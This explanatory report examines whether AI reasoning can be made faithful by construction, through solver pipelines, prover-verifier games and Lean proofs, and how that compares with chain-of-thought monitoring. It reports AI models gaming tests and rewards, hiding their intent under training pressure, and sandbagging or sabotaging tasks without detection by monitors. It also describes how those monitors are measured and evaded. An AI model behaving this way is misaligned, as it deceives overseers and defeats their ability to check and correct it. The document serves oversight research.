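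Larger models can also answer more questions without written reasoning. This weakens the argument that a model has to reason in its chain of thought because it can't compute the answer while reading the question. On such questions, a bottleneck would still make the final answer depend on the text, but the text would more often be a justification for an answer the model had already computed.

A direct measurement on a larger open model seems feasible, since Viteri and colleagues' training runs took about ten hours each and cost about $20,000 in total. Repeating them with much longer chains would take more computing, but it could show whether the accuracy loss on MMLU shrinks when the chain has room for everything the second stage needs.

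## Is it cheaper to reason freely and then write a checkable version?

A model can also reason freely, settle on an answer, and then write a version of its solution that something else can check. In a small 2026 experiment, this barely reduced accuracy. One model answered 57.0% of a set of grade-school math questions correctly, and the score was 56.9% after a second model rewrote each solution for a weaker checker. A single model that had to solve the problem and satisfy the checker in the same text scored 22.3%.

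Proofs are harder to write when a computer has to check every step. In 2025, the best public models for writing these formal proofs solved about 13% of a set of university competition problems, while models writing in ordinary prose solved about 83%. A system that planned in prose before writing the formal proof solved 70.0%.

Such a check shows whether a solution is valid but, unlike a solver pipeline, doesn't show how the model reached the answer.

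### Writing for a weaker checker

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, first trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family only to get grade-school mathematics problems right. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer as the model solved each problem in several ways, and later in training the text became largely unintelligible even though the answers were still right. Human contractors, given 45 seconds per solution, reliably judged the starting model's work, but they became slower and less accurate as training went on, especially on problems the model often got wrong.

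To keep the solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues adapted a game that Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. A prover writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct. The prompt assigns the prover one of two roles. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that score highly, and in the sneaky role it should write wrong solutions that score highly. The ideal result has two properties:

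- Completeness: the helpful prover always solves the problem correctly, and the verifier accepts its solutions.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover trained to mislead it.

Neural networks can only approximate these properties. In each round of training, the verifier first learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then trains against that verifier by reinforcement learning. Both models restart from their original state in the next round, so only the verifier's training data changes. The data now also contains the latest prover's solutions, including any that fooled the previous verifier.

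The reward compares each solution's score with the average for solutions to the same problem in the same role. The table applies the published formula to four made-up solutions.

| Verifier's score, relative to the average | Answer | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | Correct | +3 | −3 |
| +2 | Wrong | −2 | +2 |
| −1 | Correct | −1 | −1 |
| −4 | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

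Any solution that scores below average earns −1, whether or not it is right. A helpful prover can therefore do slightly better with a wrong answer that scores just above average than with a correct one that the verifier scores below average. Kirchner and colleagues chose this rule to put convincingness first. They measured progress by whether the sneaky prover took steadily longer to find wrong solutions that scored well, and this did not happen when they tried a reward that put correctness first.

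With the first reward, the game worked as the researchers had hoped. In later rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find convincing wrong solutions. Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately, and by the end those solutions were as legible as the starting model's and correct much more often. Contractors also found the sneaky prover's errors harder to spot as training went on, but this evidence is weaker because it comes from a pilot study with design flaws that the researchers acknowledge.

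The helpful prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, and this difference is called the legibility tax. Kirchner and colleagues show the accuracies as curves on a chart, and *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts them at 60% and 80%. By those figures, the helpful prover is 20 points less accurate, and its share of wrong answers is 40% instead of 20%.

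The amount of accuracy lost depends on the verifier. The training worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used for the prover's. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but its solutions were hard to read. With a verifier ten times smaller than the useful range, training was unstable and the prover was weak. The researchers had not tuned every setting for every size, so some of these differences may come from the setup. They also studied only one set of problems, all with known answers, and they note that stopping the correctness-only training earlier would have given a baseline that was less accurate but easier to read.

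### Separating the solver from the translator

In the ordinary prover-verifier game, the prover can reason only in the text that the verifier reads. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that this made the loss of accuracy larger. They suggested that one model could reason freely for the best accuracy, and a second could turn its reasoning into a justification that people can follow.

Kim and Lee, at KAIST in South Korea, built a system of this kind. They trained a solver only to get the right answer and then froze it. A translator rewrites the solver's solution for a verifier. As in the original game, the translator has two roles. The faithful translator must keep the solver's answer and make the solution convincing, and the sneaky translator must argue convincingly for a wrong answer.

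"Faithful" here means only that the translator's final answer matches the solver's, so a faithful translator could drop every step the solver took and write a different argument for the same answer. Kim and Lee prove that in an idealized version of the game, the stable outcomes are exactly those in which the translator keeps the solver's answers and the verifier accepts all its correct solutions and no wrong ones.

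The solver and translator both started from Llama-2-7B, a small open model Meta released in 2023, and the verifier started from the even smaller Qwen2-1.5B. The table gives accuracy on 1,024 test questions from an enlarged version of GSM8K.

| System | Accuracy | Gap from the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% | −47.4 |
| Solver trained only for correct answers | 57.0% | – |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% | −0.1 |
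| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% | −34.7 |

The 0.1-point difference amounts to one question. The translator gave the same answer as the solver on 99.8% of test questions, so translation could raise or lower accuracy by at most about 0.2 points. During training, any translation that changed the answer received a fixed penalty, however convincing it was.

The result shows that a translator can learn not to change answers, which is useful but not surprising. There is less evidence that the translations are easier to check. The sneaky translator needed more training in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to mislead. The faithful translator's solutions also became shorter and more structured. But Kim and Lee ran no study with human readers, and legibility improved little in a preliminary test with a smaller verifier of 0.5 billion parameters.

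The solver gets 43% of the questions wrong, and a translator that keeps every answer has to write up those solutions too. Kim and Lee's training reward discourages very convincing write-ups of wrong answers. At test time, though, the translator isn't told which answers are wrong, so the user depends on the verifier to reject them. Accuracy alone doesn't measure how often the verifier does so.

The 34.7-point accuracy loss in the ordinary game has at least two possible causes. One is the conflict that Kim and Lee set out to remove, between getting the answer right and satisfying the verifier. The other, which they suggest could be a main cause, is that the ordinary prover had no chain of thought before it wrote its solution, whereas the decoupled system had both the solver's text and the translator's. Letting the ordinary prover reason first would show how much of the loss comes from each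 cause, and Kim and Lee list that experiment as future work.

If the lack of room to reason is the main cause, most of today's reasoning models would probably lose much less accuracy, because they already write a long chain of thought before a separate, shorter solution. A developer could train only the final solution to be legible. However, results from a 7-billion-parameter model on school problems are not enough to estimate the remaining loss. On harder problems, the translator may fail to find a version that a weaker checker can follow. The answer would be as accurate as before, but the user could not check it.

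### Proofs that a computer checks

In machine-checked mathematics, that failure directly lowers the solve rate. Lean is a programming language in which people and models write proofs that a computer checks step by step. A proof either passes or fails, so a wrong argument can't get through by being persuasive, as it can with a small neural verifier. But the writer has to spell out details that a human reader would fill in.

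PutnamBench contains problems stated in Lean from the Putnam competition, a difficult annual contest for North American university students. Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Hilbert*, cite a study by Dekoninck and colleagues in which human graders found that reasoning models could solve about 83% of these problems in prose. The best public model trained to write Lean proofs solved 13.4%.

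Varambally and colleagues' own system, Hilbert, combines the two kinds of model:

1. A prover, trained to write Lean, makes four attempts at the whole problem.
2. If they all fail, a general reasoning model looks up relevant theorems and writes a proof in prose.
3. The reasoning model turns that proof into a Lean outline. Each intermediate claim carries the placeholder "sorry", which tells Lean to accept the claim for now. Lean then checks that the claims together would prove the theorem.
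4. The prover tries to prove each claim separately. If it can't, the reasoning model considers whether the claim is true and properly stated, and then attempts a short proof itself.
5. The system splits any claim that remains into smaller ones and repeats the process, up to five levels deep.

This is a form of factored decomposition in which Lean, instead of a model call, combines the subanswers. The table compares the results on PutnamBench, with gaps measured from the 83% that models reached in prose.

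| System | What it writes | Problems solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, graded by people | Prose | about 83% | – |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, the best public prover | Lean | 13.4% | −70 |
| SeedProver, a proprietary system | Lean | 50.4% | −33 |
| Hilbert, with gpt-oss-120b as the reasoning model | Lean | 13.3% | −70 |
| Hilbert, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the reasoning model | Lean | 70.0% | −13 |

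Both versions of Hilbert used the same prover, so the 57-point difference between them comes from the reasoning model. With the weaker reasoning model, planning added nothing to what the prover could do alone. The ability to reason in prose evidently limited the system's performance, even though its output is entirely formal.

Reasoning ability was not enough by itself either. On miniF2F, a set of 244 high-school competition problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro writing Lean directly solved 49.1%, even with 16,384 attempts at each problem. Hilbert, with Gemini as its reasoning model, solved 99.2%, or all but two. Varambally and colleagues describe general models as good at outlines and short proofs but poor at writing complete formal proofs, and specialized provers as the reverse.

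The 13-point gap on PutnamBench is approximate because the prose figure comes from a different study and because Varambally and colleagues give it as 82% in their conclusion. Human graders may also have accepted some incorrect prose proofs that Lean would have rejected.

The comparison also ignores the large amount of computation involved. The best version of Hilbert averaged 939 model calls and about 3.6 million tokens on each miniF2F problem that needed splitting, and the hardest problem took 22.8 million tokens. A free-form model could use some of that computation to check its own work. Still, a formal system benefits more from extra attempts because it can keep trying until one passes, while a model writing in prose has no reliable way to tell which of its attempts is correct.

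### From formal systems to prose

Results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, moved in the same direction. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes formal proofs, and AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. In 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six in ordinary language and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for gold had it been competing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). It had the same two sessions of four and a half hours as the students and no access to tools, including Lean, according to a post in the Lean community's chat archive (2025).

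The two results differ in year, problems, company and computing power, so the extra problem solved doesn't measure the accuracy lost by requiring formal proof. They do show that a general model no longer needed formal methods to do well, though people had to check its work. Three former medalists graded the proofs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, and OpenAI organized the test itself. The article also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who had said a month earlier that nobody could hire enough people to grade proofs at the scale needed to train a model.

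On research problems, checking by hand is harder still. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians posed First Proof, a set of ten unpublished problems from their own work. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organizers found that models including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review. OpenAI's internal model did better, but the company first estimated that five of its proofs were probably correct, then six, and mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of the six. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review.

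### Proving first and formalizing later

By August 2026, OpenAI was adding formal proofs after the problems had been solved. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results on long-standing open problems from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. According to a company statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the solutions, people prepared manuscripts with its help, and the model then wrote the formal versions. Quartz (2026) reports that all ten results have Lean proofs with no "sorry" placeholders, so Lean had checked every step.

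OpenAI chose which ten results to publish, so the 100% success rate in formalizing them is not typical. But it shows that the process can work on research mathematics. In 2025, the process still failed on nearly a third of competition problems.

The extra time for checking was also modest in one case where OpenAI has published figures. Its model worked for about 88 hours on a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and then for 17 hours on formalizing and verifying it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. This second stage added about a fifth to the time.

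OpenAI's next release, on October 6, 2026, was much larger, with 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. An unreleased model produced them in an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, using an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof.

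If each family answers one of the posed problems, the model claimed to have solved about 9% of them, and Lean had confirmed about 4%. In the first week, a user who accepted only Lean-confirmed answers would have had to set aside the remaining claimed solutions. This doesn't mean the model failed to formalize them, because OpenAI plans to add more Lean proofs.

There was some reason to be strict, since OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts one day after the release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen others, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to an updated citation. Lean rejects a proof with a wrong sign in a step that matters, so the faulty argument presumably had no complete formal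 version. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but worries about serious errors among those without a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

Coverage may also vary by field. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

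### What the check guarantees

In a solver pipeline, the written steps produce the answer. A model that solves first and explains later reaches its answer by free-form reasoning and then writes a separate proof, so the proof doesn't affect which answer it chooses. The checker receives the question, the answer and the proof, but not the free-form reasoning, and accepts or rejects them.

A solver pipeline's answer can therefore be faithful but wrong. Lean won't accept a proof of a false theorem, but a correct proof may not show where the answer came from. For example, a model could take the answer to an exam question from a leaked key and then write a valid solution, which the checker should accept.

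A Lean proof also establishes only its formal statement. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers gives 0 when the result would be negative, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a careless statement can be easier to prove than the problem it is meant to express. Varambally and colleagues list this among the common faults in the claims their system generated. PutnamBench avoids some of the risk because people wrote and reviewed its statements in advance. For a new result, somebody has to read the formal statement and check that it matches the question.

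For a theorem, most users would prefer the checked proof because they care whether the result is true, but a proof's origin can matter too. According to Infobae, two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. Lean can't settle that dispute or confirm OpenAI's statement that nearly every paper in the October release came from one prompt to one agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland says people should treat that statement as unverified until others can run the model.

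How a model reached its answer matters more when the answer is a decision about a person. If a model refuses someone a loan and then writes a justification, a checker might confirm that the refusal is consistent with the bank's rules. The applicant still wouldn't know whether the model refused because of those rules or because of something else in the file, such as an address.

Kirchner and colleagues accept this limit. They define legibility as whether a reader can verify a solution, regardless of how the model arrived at it, and they argue that in high-stakes settings correctness matters more than understanding the process. They also see an advantage in not training the original chain of thought to satisfy a checker. Such training could lower accuracy and might teach a model to hide its intentions, while a chain left alone remains available for monitoring. The extra computing needed to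 keep the chain easy to monitor, called the monitorability tax, is a separate issue.

That chain is then the only record of how the model found the answer, and nothing forces it to be faithful. Developers also rarely publish it in full. OpenAI's October release included Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results, but abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families.

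## Could such designs compete in frontier systems?

A frontier developer could send some types of questions to a solver pipeline today without losing accuracy, but none of the faithful designs could replace free-form reasoning for everything customers ask of a general model. Developers have instead let their models reason freely and used other models to monitor the reasoning. This monitoring does not reduce accuracy, but it has become less reliable, as OpenAI acknowledged when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

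### What adoption would require

Customers use one general model for many kinds of work, so a design has to perform well on all of them. The measured accuracy gaps vary too much to meet that requirement. The solver scored 14 points higher than free-form reasoning on the deepest questions in Wang and colleagues' tests, while Viteri and colleagues' text bottleneck lost 13 points on exam questions. The experiments do not include open-ended work, such as drafting a contract.

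These designs can also cost more and run more slowly. Running a program takes little compute, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash spent almost a quarter of its reasoning tokens on work that its programs then repeated. Symbolica's agents cost 1.8 to 7.6 times as much as the same models reasoning in text. Factored decomposition adds delay because a subquestion that depends on an earlier answer can't start until that answer arrives.

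The design also has to work under reinforcement learning that rewards correct outcomes, since that is how developers make reasoning models. A solver pipeline fits this training easily. The developer runs the program and rewards the model if the output is correct, without needing to know how the interpreter works. But a program that prints an answer worked out beforehand earns the same reward as one that computes it. Amonkar and colleagues' open models already wrote some programs that only printed such an answer, and further training could make these more common.

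Factored decomposition fits less well. Many calls contribute to one result, and a single reward at the end doesn't show how much each one helped. The model that writes the subquestions could also get a higher reward by including hints from the whole question in them, which would undo the isolation.

Finally, someone has to want the guarantee enough to pay for it.

### The alignment tax

AI safety researchers would call this kind of loss an alignment tax, meaning what a developer gives up by insisting on a system that does what people intend, compared with the best system it could build otherwise. The tax can take the form of lower performance, extra computing or a later release. In a 2019 talk, *Current Work in AI Alignment*, Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, explained that everyone will choose the aligned system if the tax is zero, and hardly anyone will if it is very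 large. In between, people can either lower the tax through research or make developers more willing to accept it, for example through rules that also bind their competitors.

A company that adopts reasoning that is faithful by construction has to accept the accuracy gap and do the extra computing and engineering. If its competitors don't do the same, it risks losing customers to them.

Ought, the organization behind *Iterated Decomposition*, argued in 2022 that the loss of accuracy was worth accepting early. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, distinguishes process-based systems, which break a task into steps that people understand and are supervised on each step, from outcome-based systems, which learn end to end from whether the final result was good.

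They argued that, in the short term, process-based systems can help where nobody can score the outcome, as with long-range forecasts and policy decisions. In the long term, they worried about powerful systems pursuing a measure of success in ways nobody wanted. They also expected that a field that had built everything around outcomes would find it hard to change course, so they wanted work on process to start at once.

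Events since 2022 support part of this argument. The industry did train its reasoning models on outcomes, and the models do exploit the measures used to score them. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes models that planned to subvert the tests in coding tasks, sometimes writing "Let's hack" in their chain of thought. But outcome training also produced large gains in accuracy that any process-based system would now have to match. Ought's case is strongest for work without checkable answers, where the accuracy gap is also hardest to measure.

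### What developers do now

Current systems reason in free text, with tool use optional. This arrangement is hard to beat because it gives developers most of the benefit of an interpreter without requiring the reasoning to be faithful by construction. In the HyperLogic results, letting models write code raised their scores by 17 to 40 points on the hardest questions.

For safety, developers rely on monitoring, in which a second model reads the first model's chain of thought and flags signs of misbehavior. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that OpenAI already uses monitoring on frontier models and on the agents it deploys internally. The documents OpenAI publishes with each release also report how monitorable its models are.

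This depends on developers not training the chain of thought directly. When OpenAI penalized models for writing down bad intentions, most of the misbehavior continued and the models hid their intent. OpenAI therefore recommends against directly applying strong training pressure to the chain of thought. That advice counts against some methods for making reasoning faithful, such as Sivakumaran and colleagues' listener training, which rewards the chain itself. A solver pipeline avoids the problem because the developer can reward the program without rewarding the chain that precedes it.

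Guan and colleagues also explain why OpenAI doesn't ask for faithfulness, which they call "too stringent a requirement" and hard or impossible to measure. For example, a model multiplying two long numbers may not write that 2 × 2 = 4. Its chain of thought then leaves out part of the real process, but a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the work.

In a design that is faithful by construction, the objection about measurement applies only to the stage where the model decides what to write. After that, nobody has to measure whether the interpreter's output came from the program, because the design ensures it. The program alone reveals little about the earlier stage, but a monitor reading the free-form chain could learn something about it. Monitoring would therefore be a useful addition to a solver pipeline.

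### What a laboratory has considered paying

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a tradeoff that a laboratory might accept to make reasoning easier to oversee. It presents 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. Some test whether a monitor can tell that a planted hint or other cue changed the model's behavior. Others use problems with only a few possible solution paths and test whether the monitor can tell which one the model took. A third group tests whether the monitor can predict a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated.

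The score, g-mean², is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of cases without the property that it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of the cases with the property and 10% of those without it scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores zero.

Monitoring the chain of thought worked far better than monitoring only actions and final outputs, and models that thought for longer were easier to monitor. There were weak spots, including very low monitorability on a task about reasoning that flatters the user.

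The researchers trained a family of models to study the effect of size, varying the computing power used in initial training a hundredfold. Each model then received the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding. They ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared monitorability at equal scores on graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and programming contests. A small model that thinks for longer could match a large model that thinks briefly, and its reasoning was easier to monitor. A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so more of its reasoning can happen without appearing in the text.

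The monitorability tax is the extra computing that the smaller model needs. In an invented example, a large model uses 10 units of computing per thousand tokens and needs 2,000 tokens to answer a question, while a small one uses 2 units per thousand and needs 15,000. The large model uses 20 units in total and the small one uses 30, so the tax is 50%. OpenAI did not take into account that the user might also wait longer.

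The same tax can also be measured as lost capability. A developer could use those 30 units to let the large model think for longer, which would make it slightly more accurate than the small one but harder to monitor. OpenAI calls this loss small and gives no single figure for the tax in its text. The company trained each model only once, and one of them fell well off the trend. It also tested capability on the same kinds of task it had used for training, so the tax could differ for other work.

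In December 2025 OpenAI wrote only that accepting the tax "may become necessary". By September 2026 it was making other sacrifices to monitor its models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that it monitors all use of Astra with tools in its external deployment, at "significant compute cost". *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that the company also paused some model development in August, partly to make sure it could monitor its models.

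This suggests that a laboratory will spend computing power and time on oversight when it sees a serious risk, but it isn't evidence that one would accept answers several points less accurate. Faithful designs therefore look more practical where extra computing can make up the lost accuracy. Retries and votes recover some of it in a solver pipeline, but they don't help when a subquestion leaves out information the model needs.

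### Monitoring after GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models were poor at controlling their reasoning on request, which would make it hard for them to hide anything in it. Six months later, OpenAI said that Astra controlled its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to write incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

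OpenAI found no sign of encoded reasoning hidden in ordinary text, and it thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reported that Astra behaved better than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehavior in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If those flags depended partly on the chain of thought, the drop could be partly because Astra's chains reveal less.

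The cause of the decline is disputed. According to the technology site The Stack, Astra often writes shorter chains, including empty or nearly empty ones, that omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. OpenAI attributes this to the model's growing ability to do tasks without first writing them out, and says it is confident that changes to the architecture were not responsible.

Press reports had focused on the architecture. Fortune (2026) describes Astra's use of looped Transformers, also known as recurrent depth, in which a model passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes anything, so it can do more reasoning outside the text. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, accepts that Astra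 uses the technique only a little, but argues that the decline is larger than the past trend in capability would predict, so something else must have changed too.

Measurements of monitorability can also mislead. Guan and colleagues saw an apparent drop late in one training run, on tests where the model is supposed to underperform on purpose, and traced it to chance. They had sampled each problem 30 times with a planted instruction and 30 times without, and kept every problem on which the instruction seemed to have any effect. By that stage the model was mostly ignoring the instruction, so many of the problems they kept showed an effect only by luck, and a monitor had nothing to find in them. When they used some of the samples to choose problems and the rest to measure monitorability, too few valid problems remained to report a result.

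Later evidence nevertheless supports a decline in monitorability. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studies two stand-ins for monitorability, namely what a model can do without writing a chain of thought and how well it can control the chain it writes. Better initial training and some architectural changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase the second. The researchers call these measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they scale.

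The next release fits that forecast. GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to its documentation as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Thezvi adds that monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

### Who might set the price

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded in November with a proposal that could change who bears the burden of oversight. He suggested that developers agree not to advance their models past a certain point until the developers reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

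The limit would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text (lower is better). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI puts the logarithm of perplexity at about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

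A shared limit would address the competitive problem behind the alignment tax, because no company would have to stop alone and lose customers, but it would be hard to measure. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If a passage carries 100 units of uncertainty, a model that splits it into 100 tokens scores 1.0 per token, and an equally good one that splits it into 140 scores 0.71. Pachocki's proposal does mention "other measurements" besides perplexity.

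Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* supports a different rule, under which companies would disclose how much unwritten reasoning their architectures allow. The paper defines a way to estimate how many sequential steps of thinking a model can do without writing any of them down.

Faithful designs might count towards Pachocki's milestone for the tasks they suit. But a laboratory can't use a solver to determine whether an agent with access to its computers is planning sabotage, which is the kind of behavior that worries developers most.

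### Guarantees on sale

Some companies already sell formal checks of answers to ordinary business questions. Amazon Web Services offers Automated Reasoning checks in Bedrock, its service for running AI models. A customer uploads a document such as a leave policy, and a language model turns it into variables and logical rules that the customer can inspect and correct. When a chatbot later answers an employee's question, models translate the exchange into the same variables. A solver then checks whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them or depends on something unstated.

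When Amazon made the product generally available in August 2025, it claimed "up to 99% verification accuracy". This is the seller's own figure and a maximum. It measures how often the verdicts are correct, not how accurate the chatbot is or what share of answers get a definite verdict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system can translate 400 of 1,000 answers clearly. At 99% accuracy, about four of those verdicts would be wrong, and the other 600 answers would have no verdict. A buyer needs to know both the verdict accuracy and the share of answers that get a verdict, just as a reader of *Logic-LM* needs both the accuracy on formulas that ran and the execution rate.

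The answer still comes from free-form reasoning, so the check doesn't make the chatbot faithful by construction, just as a Lean proof written afterwards wouldn't. A stricter design would have the solver decide whether the employee qualifies and use the model only to translate the facts and word the result. The decision would follow from the written rules and facts, which matters if the employee wants to appeal. A wrong translation would still give a wrong decision, and the chatbot could word the result badly, but the employee could compare both the translation and the wording with the policy.

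### Arguments over whether to adopt them

Lyu and colleagues argued in 2023 that faithfulness and accuracy support each other, which would make the alignment tax zero or negative. That remains plausible for long deductions and large searches, where free-form reasoning still makes mistakes, but reasoning models have removed most of the advantage on easier problems. Optional tools also bring many of the same gains, so a developer interested only in accuracy has little reason to require a program. The main argument for requiring one is now the guarantee that the reasoning is faithful.

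Young objects that translating open-ended reasoning into symbols is infeasible, and this is hard to answer for solver pipelines. Factored decomposition partly answers it because it works in ordinary language. It lost 4.2 points of accuracy on short questions in Anthropic's 2023 test, though stronger models may lose less. It also gives a much weaker guarantee of faithfulness, so anyone advocating these designs has to accept either a narrower range of tasks or a weaker guarantee.

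Others prefer to protect chain-of-thought monitoring. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from several laboratories and institutes, call it promising but imperfect and warn that it may be fragile. They recommend using it alongside other safety methods and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Monitoring's practical advantages over a faithful design are that it works on any task the model reasons about in text and leaves the answer unchanged.

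The weakness is that it has to last. Pachocki and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, both signed the 2025 paper, but in September 2026 they disagreed about Astra. According to Fortune, Kokotajlo warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. Pachocki said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting" (TNW, 2026). Tomek Korbak, the paper's first author, also worked on OpenAI's November study, which predicts that monitoring will get harder.

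Training might slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain for being informative about the model's own output, as measured by mutual information, which is how much knowing the chain reduces uncertainty about the output. The method needs no monitor during training, so the model doesn't learn to fool one. It improved monitorability in three models whose chains the researchers had deliberately made less informative, and it made unsafe responses easier to predict in unmodified models.

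This resembles the training for Viteri and colleagues' bottleneck, except that the model can still see the question when it answers. That may protect accuracy, but it gives up the guarantee. With either method, a chain can score well just by stating the answer.

Hidden reasoning could also make constraints on text a greater disadvantage. If models learn to do more of their thinking internally, a design that forces everything through written steps uses less of what the model can do, and writing the steps out takes extra computing. This applies mainly to text bottlenecks. Internal reasoning can help a model write a better program, so the accuracy gap for solver pipelines need not grow. But the guarantee would be less valuable, because the model would make more of its decisions before writing the program, which would not record them. The gap for factored decomposition could grow or shrink. A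 stronger model can do more within each isolated call, but it gains even more from seeing the whole question if the calls are limited by missing details.

### Sending only some questions to a pipeline

A developer can combine the two designs by using a router, which could be a small model, to send suitable questions to a solver pipeline and leave the rest to free-form reasoning. If rᵢ is the share of all questions that are of type i and go to the pipeline, and gᵢ is the pipeline's accuracy minus free-form accuracy on that type, then average accuracy changes by the sum of rᵢ × gᵢ compared with using free-form reasoning for everything.

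Every number in the next table is invented. The pipeline's scores include whatever its fallback contributes when a program fails to run.

| Type of question | Share of questions | Free-form accuracy | Pipeline accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations and clear rules | 10% | 96% | 97% | +1 |
| Business questions with some formal structure | 10% | 90% | 84% | −6 |
| Questions about facts | 30% | 90% | 80% | −10 |
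| Open-ended requests | 50% | 85% | 55% | −30 |

With this mix, free-form reasoning gets 88.1% right overall. The second table gives the effect of several routing rules.

| Questions sent to the pipeline | Share sent | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100% | −18.5 points |
| Calculations and clear rules | 10% | +0.1 |
| Those and the business questions | 20% | −0.5 |
| The same, plus 2% of the other types by mistake | 21.6% | −0.9 |
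| A random 2% that customers mark as high-stakes | 2% | −0.4 |

Routing keeps the average accuracy loss small because most questions never reach the pipeline. But open-ended requests do so badly in a pipeline that sending 2% of the unsuitable questions there lowers accuracy by about 0.4 points, compared with 0.6 for sending all the business questions.

Average accuracy is a poor guide for high-stakes questions. In the last row, overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, but accuracy falls by 18.5 points on the high-stakes questions, where people most want a guarantee, leaving them with the worst answers. Out of 10,000 questions, 200 would be high-stakes, and wrong answers among those would rise from about 24 to about 61. A developer should therefore route a question to a solver only if it is both important and suitable for one.

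Computing costs work the same way. If the pipeline needed, hypothetically, three times as much computing per question, sending it 20% of the questions would raise the total bill by 40%. Customers who need the guarantee could pay the extra cost themselves. An insurer might pay triple to decide whether a policy covers a claim, but not to draft emails.

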